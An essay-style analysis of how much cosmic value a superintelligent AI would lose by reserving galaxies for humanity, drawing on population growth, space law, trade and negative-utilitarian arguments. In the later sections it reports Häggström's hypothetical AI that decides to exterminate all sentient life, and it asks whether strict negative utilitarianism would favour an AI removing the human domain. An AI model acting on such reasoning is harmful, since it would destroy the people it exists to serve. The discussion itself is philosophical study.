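Few people have any opinion about a galaxy ten billion light years away, so even a slight wish to see good done might be enough to make them give it up. Suppose someone gets ln x units of satisfaction from x units of resources for themselves, and εy from y units put to the best use, where ε is small. They keep 1/ε units and give up the rest, however rich they are. If 1/ε units is one star's worth of resources and they are entitled to 2.5 galaxies, they keep one star out of 250 billion. But if they also have a selfish desire that never levels off, which adds δx to their satisfaction, they keep everything when δ is even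 slightly greater than ε.

*Convergence and Compromise*, a 2025 essay by Moorhouse and MacAskill for the research organisation Forethought, gives examples of such wants. Someone might value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want more galaxy-sized works of art than a rival has. MacAskill imagines people collecting galaxies like stamps. The essay notes that billionaires own about $16 trillion and give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6 per cent of the $800 billion their wealth would earn at a 5 per cent return. This is weak evidence about what people would do with distant galaxies, because a fortune on Earth also buys power over other people, unlike a galaxy too far away to affect anyone.

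Extrapolation should correct some selfish or mistaken wants, but Forethought's essay gives reasons to doubt that it would lead everyone to want the same things. People now agree on the value of health, wealth and freedom largely because these are useful for almost any purpose. That agreement could disappear once technology let people pursue their final aims directly. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, so views that are close together now may end up far apart after much more of it.

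Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss people who make their own decisions and may ignore good advice. An AI that extrapolated everyone's wishes would do the reflecting for them, so their ignoring advice would matter less. But it would also ask what people would want if they were more like the people they wish to be, and many people don't wish to be impartial. In one of the essay's examples, you are buying your partner a birthday present and suspect that after countless years of moral reflection you could no longer justify favouring them. Most people would buy the present anyway, and would want an AI to respect that choice.

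Even perfect knowledge might not be enough. The essay argues that if there is a moral truth, most people would probably find it alien, and they could learn it without wanting to act on it. If there isn't one, even two people who want to maximise pleasure may disagree about which experiences are best and what size of brain produces them most efficiently. A universe can then be "far from best" only by somebody's standards, and nearly everyone could say that of a universe designed to please somebody else.

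The loss could be enormous even if people chose something pleasant. Suppose they wanted a common-sense utopia of a hundred billion people around every star. Jones's *Future Exponential Economic Growth in Space* gives the world's energy use as about 2,100 watts per person. At that rate, each utopia would use about half a trillionth of the output of a star like the Sun. If the remaining light were wasted, the universe would achieve no more than about 5 × 10⁻¹³ of its possible value on a linear view. If people were happy for the AI to use the remaining light, they could have all their utopias with almost no loss of value.

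MacAskill guesses that if humanity survives, the future will achieve 5 to 10 per cent of its potential value, leaving aside the risk of suffering on a vast scale. In his earlier book *What We Owe the Future*, he put the figure below 1 per cent. He wasn't estimating what a superintelligence would achieve by carrying out humanity's extrapolated volition, but if it did in every galaxy what people would otherwise have done there, the share of value retained might be similarly low.

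### A population that keeps growing

Suppose a population of ten billion grows by 1 per cent a year, and each star has room for ten billion people. To fill the Milky Way's 10¹¹ stars, the population must multiply by 10¹¹, which takes ln(10¹¹)/ln(1.01), or about 2,500 years. Filling the 10²² stars of the reachable universe would take only twice as long.

Packing people more tightly hardly changes this. Jones, a NASA engineer, calculates that the Sun gives out about two billion times as much energy as the Earth receives. A civilisation that already used all the sunlight reaching Earth and grew by 1.1 per cent a year would need the Sun's whole output after 1,967 years. If each star in the example had room for a billion times as many people, filling them all would take about 2,100 years longer.

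But nobody can travel faster than light. After T years, people can have spread at most T light years from Earth. There are about 0.004 stars per cubic light year near the Sun, so if stars were equally dense everywhere, about 0.017 × T³ of them would be within reach. The population needs 1.01^T stars. It runs out of room after about 1,860 years, when it needs a hundred million stars and light has crossed less than 2 per cent of the galaxy. (The Milky Way is a thin disc, so in practice people would run out sooner. At a tenth of light speed it would take about 970 years.)

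From then on, the population can grow only as fast as the volume within reach, which increases by a fraction 3/T each year, or 0.16 per cent in year 1,860 and 0.03 per cent in year 10,000. If every new person has a right to room, a population that could grow by 1 per cent a year will want each new star as soon as anyone can get there. The speed of light therefore slows the growth of human claims, but people would still end up with nearly all the stars in the reachable universe, because the hundred million they reached before running out of room are a negligible part of the total.

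The population might stop growing by itself, but the AI cannot count on that unless every community eventually stops growing. Jones notes that annual growth fell from a peak of 2.2 per cent in the early 1960s to 1.1 per cent, and that the populations of countries such as Japan and Russia were expected to shrink. If the population levelled off at ten trillion, it would need only a thousand stars. But if one person in a million belonged to a community that grew by 1 per cent a year while everyone else's numbers stayed constant, that community would take only about 1,400 years longer to fill the galaxy than the whole of humanity would at the same rate.

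To a total utilitarian, a crowded domain with a vast number of modestly happy people could still be worth a great deal. On what Moorhouse and MacAskill call a critical-level view, only wellbeing above some positive threshold adds value, so the same people might add very little.

### Would a limit on births be a harm?

The AI could keep s small by limiting how many children people have. A child who is never conceived doesn't suffer from the limit, but would-be parents lose a freedom that many regard as a right. If the harm constraint covers that loss, it may forbid the limit.

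The AI could instead leave people free to have children but refuse to enlarge the human domain. Families would then have to divide the same stars among more and more descendants. If those descendants became poor, whether the AI could stand by would depend on how its harm constraint is worded. If it must prevent all harm, it would have to keep handing over galaxies, but if it must only avoid causing harm directly, it could keep the boundary and offer contraception.

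Growth has to stop in any case because, as *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026) points out, the reachable volume is fixed. Long before people filled it, those living near the Sun would be thousands of light years from the nearest empty star, and they would have to keep births roughly equal to deaths even if humanity owned every galaxy. Giving people the whole reachable universe instead of only the Milky Way would therefore let families at the frontier keep growing for longer, but most families would still have to stop. That is a real benefit to people at the frontier, but a weak reason to give up 20 billion galaxies.

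### Uploads, copies and who counts as human

Digital people could run out of room much sooner. Suppose people could upload, continuing as software that reproduces their minds, and the number of copies doubled every year. Starting from ten billion, and with the same room around each star, they would need the entire galaxy after 37 years, when only about 850 stars would be within reach.

Shulman and Bostrom describe how this affects ordinary institutions. If digital minds have the same right to a basic income as anyone else, the equal payment has to fall towards what a digital mind needs to survive, which is too little to feed a human. If they each have a vote, they soon control taxation and property law. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that if human values are distinctively important, a future run by such a majority might lose almost everything worthwhile. If each digital person also had a right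 to a share of the galaxies, the digital majority would get practically all of them.

One remedy is to make copies share a single claim. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that someone who made duplicates of themselves might have to share their own vote with them, and designers could treat land the same way. In the comments on *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, a 2026 LessWrong post about claims to space, one reader worried that people would defeat any later division of resources by cloning themselves or secretly raising loyal offspring. The author replied that the rules could treat clones as part of the same entity. This keeps s from growing but is hard on the copies, who may have little in common after a thousand years and did not choose to be born with only a fraction of a claim.

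The simpler rule, that only biological people count as human, would let an AI forbidden to harm humans destroy someone's uploaded grandmother to use the hardware she runs on. Designers can avoid this by fully protecting every upload from harm but giving claims to resources only to the people alive when the rules take effect and to their heirs.

Shulman and Bostrom ask whether any privilege for humans would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. One defence of such privilege is that people are entitled to favour members of their own community, but a digital colleague may belong to that community more than a distant human stranger does. They also compare humans to minorities that society protects at some expense, such as disabled people, white rhinos and the British royal family. That comparison supports preserving a human domain but not expanding it.

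Counting uploads as part of humanity may also make a large human share less wasteful. In Shulman and Bostrom's illustration, a digital mind gets 120 times as much life from the same energy, so if a universe full of biological people had an h of 0.005, one full of equally happy uploads would have an h of 0.6. The loss is greatest if people claim everything and stay biological.

### Who owns a galaxy that nobody has reached?

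People might be entitled to the other galaxies whether or not they need them. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids nations to appropriate any part of outer space by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means, and describes the exploration and use of space as the province of all mankind. The treaty predates the first Moon landing and leaves much unsettled, even about mining. The Space Review's *Space mining* describes the legal uncertainty over whether, and on what conditions, anyone may extract minerals in space.

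Support for treating space as common property seems to be weakening. The Brookings Register opinion piece *Capitalism and the cosmos* (2025) notes that the major space powers never backed the 1979 Moon Agreement. The United States, Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have since set up licensing systems for space resources, while Russia and China defend treating space as common property. Martinez and Johnson (2026), in *Is space a Global Common?*, argue that declining acceptance of the idea limits its usefulness for governing space.

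First come, first served is the alternative that needs the least agreement. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculated how quickly a civilisation could send probes to every galaxy within range. It would dismantle Mercury to build a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. They estimated that dismantling the planet would take about 31 years if mining were automated and each new collector powered further work. The swarm would then power launchers for the probes, each carrying a 30-gram machine that could copy itself on arrival. As a safety margin, the civilisation would send two of the slower probes to each galaxy, or 40 of the fastest.

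| How the probe slows down | Launch speed, compared with light | Galaxies reached | Launch energy, as time at the swarm's full power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.13 billion | 2 hours 20 minutes |

These totals are lower than Ord's 20 billion partly because the probes coast, and a coasting probe loses speed relative to the galaxies around it as space expands. A civilisation that stopped along the way and launched again would get further. The method depends on very small machines. If each weighed 500 tons, the launches would need the swarm's full output for about 900 to 11,400 years.

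Someone could therefore launch probes within a few decades to claim billions of galaxies, although the probes would take billions of years to reach the furthest. If the AI launched them for its own moral purposes, s would stay small. If it launched them on behalf of a company or a government, the AI's owners would control nearly everything. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that this rule would give the cosmos to whoever was most willing and able to grab it. *A nightwatchman on every probe*, a 2026 essay on policing space, adds that a free-for-all would reward people for racing. But a faster probe may overtake one launched earlier. If we ignore cosmic expansion, a probe travelling at 99 per cent of light speed to a galaxy a billion light years away could leave ten million years after one travelling at 98 per cent and still arrive first.

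Equal shares would give each of eight billion people about 2.5 galaxies. If all the galaxies together were worth as much as all the world's assets in early 2026, roughly $500 trillion, each galaxy would be worth $25,000. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that many galaxies would go to people who had no use for them, would waste them, or would do harm with them. If people could sell their galaxies, some of this waste would disappear, but ownership might become very unequal. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a path on which governments delay superintelligence until 2040. In its epilogue, people sell their claims for assets on Earth. According to *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, this leaves those who were rich before superintelligence in permanent control of the cosmos.

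The post compares this to Russian privatisation after the Soviet Union collapsed, when ordinary people received shares in state companies and sold them cheaply, and a few owners took control. It proposes a ban on selling, leasing or borrowing against one's share of space. This would protect people from being cheated, but it would also prevent someone with no use for 2.5 galaxies from selling them to somebody who would fill them with good lives. Owners could still let the AI use their galaxies for free. If nine in ten kept theirs idle, retained value would be 0.1.

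Under common ownership, everybody owns everything and has to decide collectively how to use it. If the AI needed everyone's consent, one person could keep it out of 20 billion galaxies. If it needed a majority, the outcome would depend on what most people wanted.

None of these rules matters to an AI that ignores property. *On owning galaxies* calls it a failure of imagination to expect that shares in AI companies will one day buy moons and galaxies. An AI under the moral rightness target would respect human ownership only if morality required it. It is hard to see why living on Earth in a particular century should give someone a strong moral claim to a galaxy that no human has visited. If designers write these claims into the AI's goal anyway, they reduce the value it can achieve.

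### Trading distant galaxies for nearby benefits

Even if people own every galaxy, they may not want to keep them all. Forethought's essay describes a world where most people hold fairly ordinary moral views and a minority are total utilitarians. The majority turn the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia, the utilitarians get every other galaxy, and each group gets nearly everything it wants. The essay argues that a small minority could acquire those galaxies through trade, as a rich collector might buy most of the coins that bear Julius Caesar's portrait.

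Equal shares show how favourable the terms could be. Each of eight billion people would own 2.5 distant galaxies and about 12 stars in the Milky Way. If one person in a million were a utilitarian, these 8,000 people would own about 100,000 nearby stars between them. They could offer one star to every 80,000 of the others in return for 200,000 galaxies. Anyone who cared only about the Milky Way should accept. A superintelligence with impartial aims could offer more, such as medical care or a few million extra years of life. (Under the permissibility target it would have no aims of its own to bargain for, so people with impartial aims would have to do the trading.)

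Moorhouse and MacAskill think technology would make such deals easier, because superintelligent negotiators could find them and write contracts that nobody could break. Groups could also combine their aims. For example, people who cared only about bliss and people who cared mainly about wisdom might agree to create beings with plenty of both, and each group might get more of what it wanted than if they had divided the resources.

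The bargain fails if too many people want more galaxies without limit, because both sides then value each galaxy so highly that neither can offer the other a good trade. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that altruists will be about ten times as common among people whose wants are roughly linear as among people in general. If one person in a hundred is altruistic, altruists would then be one in ten of the people competing for distant galaxies. If they got a tenth of the galaxies and put them to the best use while the others did nothing of value, retained value would be 0.1. It would be lower if the altruists disagreed about what was best.

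*Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* gives a reason to expect linear wants. It argues that mansions may lose their appeal, but a thousand galaxies hold about a thousand times as much usable energy as one and so could support about a thousand times as many years of life. It suggests that people could mine distant shares and send the output home. But about 17.5 billion of the 20 billion galaxies are too far away for anything to be sent back to the Milky Way, even at light speed, so they could not extend the life of anyone who stayed here. Only people who were willing to move there, or who valued having copies of themselves there, would have a selfish reason to keep them.

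Political power can block trade too. Forethought's essay warns that a majority could ban goods that it doesn't value and a minority values highly. If only a few people hold power, perhaps none of them will have the right moral view. A reader called OscarD pointed out in the comments on MacAskill's summary that a small random group is also more likely to contain an unusually large share of people who do. MacAskill agreed, but said that the greater variation was still bad on average if trade let a few well-motivated people achieve a lot. Suppose one person in a hundred has the right view. A single ruler chosen at random has a 99 per cent chance of lacking it, whereas a million people who share power will almost certainly include thousands who can trade on its behalf. (Threats are a further danger to any bargain.)

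An AI that carried out humanity's extrapolated volition might reach the same result without a market. If it weighed how strongly people cared, it could give distant galaxies to the few who cared about them and nearby stars to everyone else. If it followed the majority on each question, people with a mild preference for an empty sky could outvote a minority on what that minority cared about most. Protecting humanity could therefore sacrifice more or less of the achievable value depending on how the AI combined the same wishes.

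### A boundary agreed in advance

Moorhouse and MacAskill note that people whose wants mostly level off might settle for little if they bargained now. Once they were extremely rich, any remaining wants would be linear in resources and much harder to satisfy. This favours agreeing on a boundary early, before people get used to the idea of owning galaxies.

*Carving up the future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that governments and AI companies could make hasty decisions about the cosmos that would be very hard to reverse. It compares these to the agreement between Spain and Portugal to divide the non-Christian world, reached within 15 months of Columbus's return in 1493. The two countries had no maps of the Americas, and Columbus insisted for the rest of his life that he had reached Asia. Their dividing line was less permanent than they intended. England, France and the Netherlands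 ignored it, and Brazil now extends far to the west of it.

One compromise would be to allocate space in stages. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* suggests dividing up everything within 1,000 light years now and allocating each further 1,000-light-year shell through a later competition or civic process. At the density of stars near the Sun, the first allocation would cover about 17 million stars out of 10²². Later generations would have a say, but a population that had grown in the meantime could vote itself every new shell. To keep s small, the agreement would have to cap the human share at a level that later votes could not raise.

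People born thousands of years later could fairly ask why they should accept a maximum they never agreed to. Shulman and Bostrom recognise that a compromise can look attractive beforehand and still be wrong to enforce afterwards. They propose asking whether we would accept similar measures among humans. People inherit borders and constitutions they had no part in making, and these seem easier to justify when they leave everyone enough to live well. A galaxy would be enough for a very large number of people, as long as they didn't insist on unlimited growth.

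Distance would help make the agreement permanent. If a civilisation expands at more than 26 per cent of light speed, most of the volume it eventually occupies can never send a signal home, according to *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*. Later generations in the Milky Way could not supervise what happened there, so probes would have to carry the agreed rules with them. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* points out that compliance would be hard to check. Suppose Earl, on Earth, agrees to make some hedonium if Andy, in the Andromeda galaxy, runs copies of Earl. From a distance, a computer running hedonium might look just like one running Earl.

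The boundary would be hardest to maintain near the Milky Way. Gravity holds the Milky Way, Andromeda and dozens of smaller galaxies together in the Local Group, so cosmic expansion will never carry Andromeda out of people's reach. It would therefore be sensible to give humanity the whole group from the start. The group is only a few parts in 20 billion of the total, and in the very distant future every galaxy outside it will be too far away for anyone inside to claim.

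## What if human life counts as a net negative?

A boundary limits how many galaxies people can use, but not how much they suffer inside it. If life in the human domain does more harm than good, h is negative, and sparing humanity loses the good the AI could have done with those resources and adds the net harm of the lives lived there.

Several gloomy views of human life are easy to confuse, but they differ on whether anything good can be done with the other 20 billion galaxies. That difference affects the size of the loss far more than what the views imply about people. One unhappy galaxy is usually a tiny part of the total if happiness elsewhere has value, but if it has none, the human domain may be the only thing left to evaluate.

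### Lives that are worse than they seem

In a footnote to his post about the Milky Way preserve, Häggström imagines an AI that discovers that hedonistic utilitarianism is true and that every sentient being suffers more than it enjoys. The best possible total for the world is then zero, which requires that no sentient beings exist, so the AI tries to exterminate all sentient life. Häggström says that many people, himself included, report being mostly happy, but he sees no reason why evolution could not have given us delusional views about our own happiness.

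This AI counts a unit of pain exactly as heavily as a unit of pleasure, and bases its conclusion on a factual claim. *The world destruction argument* (Knutsson, 2019) cites the philosopher David Benatar's view that human life is much worse than most people think, and that biases make people's ratings of their own lives unreliable. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) reviews research suggesting that people on average never fully recover from disability, widowhood or divorce, while the happiness they gain from a marriage or a new job fades almost completely. It also mentions a study of slum-dwellers who were less satisfied than richer people but more satisfied than one might expect, though that study mainly measured how people judged their lives rather than how often they felt bad.

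All of this evidence is about evolved creatures, but Häggström's scenario requires every possible mind to contain more suffering than pleasure, including minds that a superintelligence designs for bliss. Natural selection might explain why people overrate their happiness, but it gives no reason to think that hedonium would suffer. If people are miserable and hedonium is possible, the AI would still fill the other galaxies with hedonium. Suppose the human galaxy produces 1 per cent as much net suffering per unit of resources as hedonium produces pleasure. Then h is −0.01, and the preserve loses 5.05 × 10⁻¹¹ of the achievable value instead of 5 × 10⁻¹¹.

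The stronger claim would be true if no experience were ever better than neutral. Knutsson believes this, and writes that even at moments of major accomplishment he has mainly felt relief. Sotala and Gloor describe a related idea, found in Epicureanism and Buddhism, that happiness is the absence of suffering, so pleasure helps only by distracting us from discomforts and cravings. Hedonium would then be no better than empty space. Most of the support for this view comes from introspection, and many people who introspect conclude the opposite. Knutsson thinks the disagreement is partly about how to label experiences, and is unsure what more anyone can say to settle it.

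### Suffering that counts for more

Many people think it is more important to prevent suffering than to create happiness, but still think happiness is worth creating. Suppose each unit of suffering counts w times as much as a unit of pleasure. If the human domain produces g units of pleasure and b units of suffering from resources that would yield one unit of pleasure as hedonium, then

h = g − w × b.

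Setting aside one galaxy would lose half the achievable value only if h were about −10 billion. If people turned their galaxy into a hell that produced suffering as efficiently as hedonium produces pleasure, b would be 1 and w would have to be about ten billion. Ordinary human life produces suffering much less efficiently. If b is 0.01, w would have to be about a trillion. With that b, a weight of 1,000 would make h only −10 (ignoring the pleasure), and the loss would be 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the achievable value.

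Enormous suffering would barely change these fractions. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that one star could support 10²⁵ minds. If all 10¹¹ stars in the Milky Way did so, and one mind in a million lived in hellish conditions, there would be 10³⁰ victims. They call this an astronomical suffering outcome, meaning one with more suffering than all of Earth's history. Yet on a linear view with equal weights, retained value would probably still be above 0.9999999999. Häggström's complaint about the phrase "in fractional terms" seems even stronger here, because happy beings in other galaxies do nothing for the victims.

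A very large weight on suffering also affects what the AI should do outside the human domain. If w is a trillion, a galaxy of hedonium is worthless once it contains one unit of suffering for every trillion units of pleasure. A one-in-a-trillion chance that the project would produce as much suffering as the pleasure intended would cancel its expected benefit. An AI that weighed suffering so heavily might decide not to settle the other galaxies. Protecting humanity would then lose a large share of the achievable value, mainly because the total achievable value would be so small.

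A life can count as a negative even when it contains more happiness than suffering. Critical-level views, as Moorhouse and MacAskill describe them, subtract value for every life that falls below the critical level. A future full of happy but very short-lived beings might therefore be worse than an empty one. A galaxy of mildly happy people could have a negative h for the same reason, but the loss would still be very small if the AI filled the other galaxies with lives far above the critical level.

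### Suffering that no happiness can outweigh

Some people think no finite weight is enough for the worst suffering. On this view, called lexical threshold negative utilitarianism, some lives are so terrible that adding even one makes the outcome worse, however many happy lives are added with it. In *The weight of suffering*, Mogensen (2022) shows how this follows from premises many people find plausible, though he doesn't claim we should accept the view.

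His first premise is that some number of tortured lives, perhaps ten billion, is worse than any number of lives that are almost worth living. His second is that enough lives not worth living can outweigh any amount of happiness, even if each falls only just short of being worth living. He also assumes that we can always compare two populations, that "at least as good as" is transitive, and that people unaffected by a choice make no difference to which option is better.

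Suppose one tortured life were no worse than some number k of barely bad lives. Then ten billion tortured lives would be no worse than ten billion times k barely bad ones, which contradicts the first premise. So one tortured life must be worse than any number of barely bad lives. By the second premise, some number of barely bad lives would outweigh all the happiness in a population. One tortured life is worse than those lives, so it outweighs the happiness too.

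Mogensen doesn't discuss a human preserve, but on this view, one tortured life in the Milky Way would make the whole future worse than an empty universe, even if 20 billion other galaxies were full of bliss. We couldn't put a finite number on the retained value, because adding more happy galaxies could never make up for that life. If nobody's life was that bad, happiness would count as usual and the loss would fall back to about 5 × 10⁻¹¹. The loss therefore depends on the worst lives in the preserve and hardly at all on the number of stars it contains.

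Both premises are open to doubt. One could accept that a vast number of barely bad lives is worse than ten billion lives of agony, or hold that some lives are so good, perhaps because they have autonomy and meaning, that they justify any number of barely bad ones. Mogensen thinks it helps much less to say that some populations are not comparable, because it still follows that some fixed number of tortured lives outweighs any amount of happiness. If that number is ten billion and there will be 10²⁸ future people, an estimate he cites, we should expect ten billion such lives even if each person's chance of leading one is only one in 10¹⁸.

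Supporters sometimes appeal to Ursula K. Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", about a city whose happiness depends on keeping one child in abominable misery. Readers sympathise with the people who leave, and Mogensen suggests this is because the city wrongs the child by using her. He no longer sympathises with them when he imagines that the child lives in a far-off country and the city's happiness doesn't depend on her suffering, though the philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld still does. Bostrom's preserve resembles this second version, because the hedonium doesn't depend on anyone's misery and the AI could rescue a tortured person in the Milky Way without giving up the hedonium.

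### Where to put zero

Strict negative utilitarianism is simpler and more extreme. Knutsson defines it as the view that an act is right if and only if no alternative would lead to less total suffering. Happiness counts for nothing, so filling 20 billion galaxies with pleasure is no better than leaving them empty. The best attainable outcome has no suffering at all, not even a single headache.

Counting human life as a net negative breaks the scale of achievable value. If extinction would end all suffering, it is as good as the best feasible future. The scale's 0 and 1 then represent equally good outcomes, so calculating retained value requires dividing by zero. If the AI's own galaxies contain no suffering, the entire shortfall from the best feasible future is the suffering of people in their domain.

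The answer is finite if we choose a different zero. Suppose that 0 is a future in which people settle every galaxy by themselves and 1 is a future without suffering. If people would suffer equally in each galaxy, confining them to one prevents all but one 20-billionth of the suffering, so retained value is 1 − 5 × 10⁻¹¹. A total utilitarian gets the same figure for the preserve if nothing people do in it has any value.

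Human extinction might also leave a great deal of suffering behind. Suppose every reachable galaxy has one planet with as much wild-animal suffering as Earth, and the AI could end all of it. A value of 0 represents the future in which humanity dies out and nobody helps the animals. If the human domain contains as much suffering as 100 million such planets, it cancels 0.5 per cent of the good the AI does elsewhere. If people settle all 10¹¹ stars in the Milky Way and each has an Earth's worth of suffering around it, the domain contains five times as much suffering as the AI prevents. Retained value is then −4, which is far worse than extinction.

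Moving the scale's zero point changes the fraction of value lost but not which future is better. If the AI could remove the human domain without causing suffering anywhere else, strict negative utilitarianism would favour doing so on all of these scales. If the fraction lost is small, someone might still accept the domain in return for better odds of ending suffering elsewhere.

### Benatar's asymmetry

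The philosopher David Benatar (2012), in *Every Conceivable Harm*, argues that coming into existence is always a harm. In his view, pain is bad and pleasure is good, but the absence of pain is good even if nobody is there to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. Never existing therefore has the advantage of avoiding pain, and missing out on pleasure is no disadvantage. He concludes that never existing is better for a person than even a very happy life with a little pain in it.

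Benatar supports the asymmetry by arguing that it explains four common judgements. We have a duty not to create miserable people but no duty to create happy ones. It is strange to cite a child's own interests as a reason to have it, but not as a reason to avoid having it. If we create a child who suffers, we can regret it for the child's sake, but if we don't create a happy child, there is no one for whose sake we can regret it. And we are sad about people who suffer in distant places, but we don't mourn the happy people who could have lived on uninhabited planets. If this last judgement is right, leaving 20 billion galaxies empty would not be a tragedy.

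Thaddeus Metz objects that, even if the asymmetry is true, we need to know how much pain and pleasure a life contains before calling its creation a harm. Benatar replies that the amounts don't matter, because existence has no advantage to weigh against even a small pain. Draper (2023), in *Benatar and Beyond*, accepts the asymmetry but rejects Benatar's conclusion. On Draper's account, a person's pleasure has value only if that person exists at some time. By the standards that apply if Jane Doe exists, her exceptionally happy life is better than never existing. By the standards that apply if she never exists, never existing is better, because her pleasure has no value and her pain would still be bad. Since neither set of standards has priority, Draper concludes that neither outcome is better for her.

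Benatar's argument is against starting lives, so an AI that accepted it could let everyone now alive live for as long as they liked. But almost everyone in a preserve that lasted for billions of years would be someone not yet born, and he thinks creating each of them would be a harm. On his view, creating hedonium would not benefit anyone either, because a life containing only good "is neither a harm nor a benefit", as the philosopher Campbell Brown quotes him.

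Draper notes that Benatar asks what is better for the person and leaves open whether a happy life makes the world better. Benatar's asymmetry therefore doesn't settle how much the preserve loses. Someone could accept it and still think that galaxies full of happy people improve the universe.

### What people might do with a galaxy of their own

Animals as well as people would probably suffer in a human domain. If settlers took whole ecosystems with them, wild animals would vastly outnumber people. Mogensen cites an estimate of 10,000 trillion ants on Earth. One such planet for every thousand stars in the Milky Way would mean about 10²⁴ ants.

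It is hard to say whether wild animals' lives are good or bad on balance. A cod may produce a million young, nearly all of which die early, so painful deaths could outweigh all the enjoyment in the species. Mogensen points out that such young animals may be barely conscious, in which case their lives might fall only slightly short of being worth living. According to his second premise, enough of these lives could still outweigh any amount of human happiness.

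Experts disagree about farm animals too. Knutsson reports that an agricultural economist, F. Bailey Norwood, and an animal welfare expert, Sara Shields, rated the lives of American farm animals on a scale from −10 to 10. Norwood gave chickens raised for meat a 3 and Shields gave them a −8, though they agreed that caged laying hens fare terribly, rating them −8 and −7. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the suffering from animal farming may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing so far. If people took factory farming to other stars, h could be negative even if every human was happy.

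Digital minds might fare even worse. Sotala and Gloor worry that people could use advanced technology to keep criminals alive for endless torture, or to fill games with sentient characters who exist only for players to hurt. A player today may kill thousands of computer-controlled opponents in a single game. If ten billion players each killed a thousand sentient characters a week, 10¹³ would die every week, over a thousand times the number of people now alive.

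Designers could protect people's lives and resources but forbid cruelty, and most people might lose very little. Sotala and Gloor cite an argument that people are generally "not evil, just lazy", and tolerate factory farming because it is the most efficient way to produce meat. A superintelligence could supply meat made without animals, and game characters that feel nothing. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, suggests lifelike robot animals that stop being able to suffer when eaten, and simulated wildlife that skips the painful computations.

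Someone who loves real wilderness might not accept a robot deer. Enforcement would also be intrusive, because the AI would have to inspect every computer that could run a mind. If its harm constraint forbids such interference, the designers would need to add an exception. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that future decision-makers might tolerate some suffering to protect autonomy, which would make the future much worse if suffering deserves extreme weight.

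The table compares the losses from a free human galaxy and from one where the AI prevents cruelty. The row with a weight of 1,000 is based on the assumptions that b is 0.01 in the free galaxy, that preventing cruelty cuts suffering to a ten-thousandth of that, and that the pleasure in the domain is negligible.

| Moral view | Full freedom | No cruelty |
|---|---|---|
| Pain and pleasure count equally, and human lives are slightly negative | About 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | About 5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
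| Suffering counts 1,000 times as much as pleasure | 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | About 5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| No happiness can outweigh a tortured life | The future is worse than an empty universe if one such life occurs | About 5 × 10⁻¹¹ if none occurs |
| Only suffering counts | All the suffering in the domain is a loss | A smaller loss, since illness and grief may remain |
| Coming into existence is always a harm | Every birth is a harm | Every birth is still a harm, though probably a smaller one |

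Preventing cruelty makes the greatest difference if no amount of happiness can outweigh a tortured life. It would have to be very reliable, though, because a single failure would be enough. (Accidents and diseases can also make a life unbearable, so the AI would have to offer people good medical care as well.)

### The world-destruction objection

In 1958, R. N. Smart objected that negative utilitarianism implies a duty to destroy the world painlessly if one can. The Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius had raised the same problem in 1955 for his own view that good things cannot make up for some evils. Many philosophers have taken the objection as a reason to prefer traditional utilitarianism, which gives happiness and suffering equal weight.

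Knutsson replies that traditional utilitarianism faces a similar objection. Traditional utilitarianism implies that killing everyone would be right if the killer could replace them with beings who had slightly more total wellbeing, even if the world was already a paradise without suffering. Bostrom's hedonium example is a case of this. Knutsson finds killing for the sake of more happiness harder to accept than killing to prevent something worse, as when a police officer shoots someone who is about to kill members of the public.

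That comparison favours the negative utilitarian only when the suffering is serious. Knutsson acknowledges the accusation that negative utilitarianism would also permit killing everyone in a paradise to prevent one brief, mild pain, which is hardly like stopping a murderer. He seems right that someone who rejects negative utilitarianism because of Smart's objection has a similar reason to reject traditional utilitarianism. But this doesn't show that either theory is acceptable, and anyone who thinks it is simply wrong to kill innocent people can reject both.

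Johan Gustafsson grants that many common objections to negative utilitarianism also apply to traditional utilitarianism, but he has proposed new ones that he thinks apply only to the negative kind. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"* argues that traditional utilitarianism faces analogous and worse cases. Häyry (2023), in *Exit Duty Generator*, bases negative utilitarianism on needs instead of pleasure and pain to avoid a duty to end all sentient life. Mogensen points out that the lexical threshold view ranks outcomes without prescribing actions, so it is compatible with a ban on killing.

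A human preserve is easier to reconcile with traditional utilitarianism than with strict negative utilitarianism, even if both are equally vulnerable to Smart's objection. A traditional utilitarian who spares humanity gives up about one part in 20 billion of the possible good. A strict negative utilitarian can weigh the suffering in the preserve only against any suffering the AI prevents elsewhere.

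### Reasons to spare humanity anyway

In May 2025, a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, and cited antinatalism, the view that it is wrong to bring new sentient beings into existence. Benatar responded in The Philosophical Salon that he has repeatedly opposed violence. He is not a utilitarian, and he thinks killing people seriously harms them and violates their right to decide whether their lives are worth continuing, whereas never existing deprives nobody of anything. He also thinks people should be legally free to have children, even though he believes having them is wrong. An AI that shared all these views would not kill people, and it might let them go on having children.

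Tomasik, who wants above all to reduce suffering, gives strategic reasons for compromise. He imagines deep ecologists, who want to preserve nature as it is, competing with animal welfarists for control of a powerful AI. If each side has a 50 per cent chance of winning and values complete victory at 100, fighting has an expected value of 50 for each. If the welfarists instead agreed to eliminate only 60 per cent of suffering wild animals, choosing the ones the ecologists care about least, each side might get 60 for certain.

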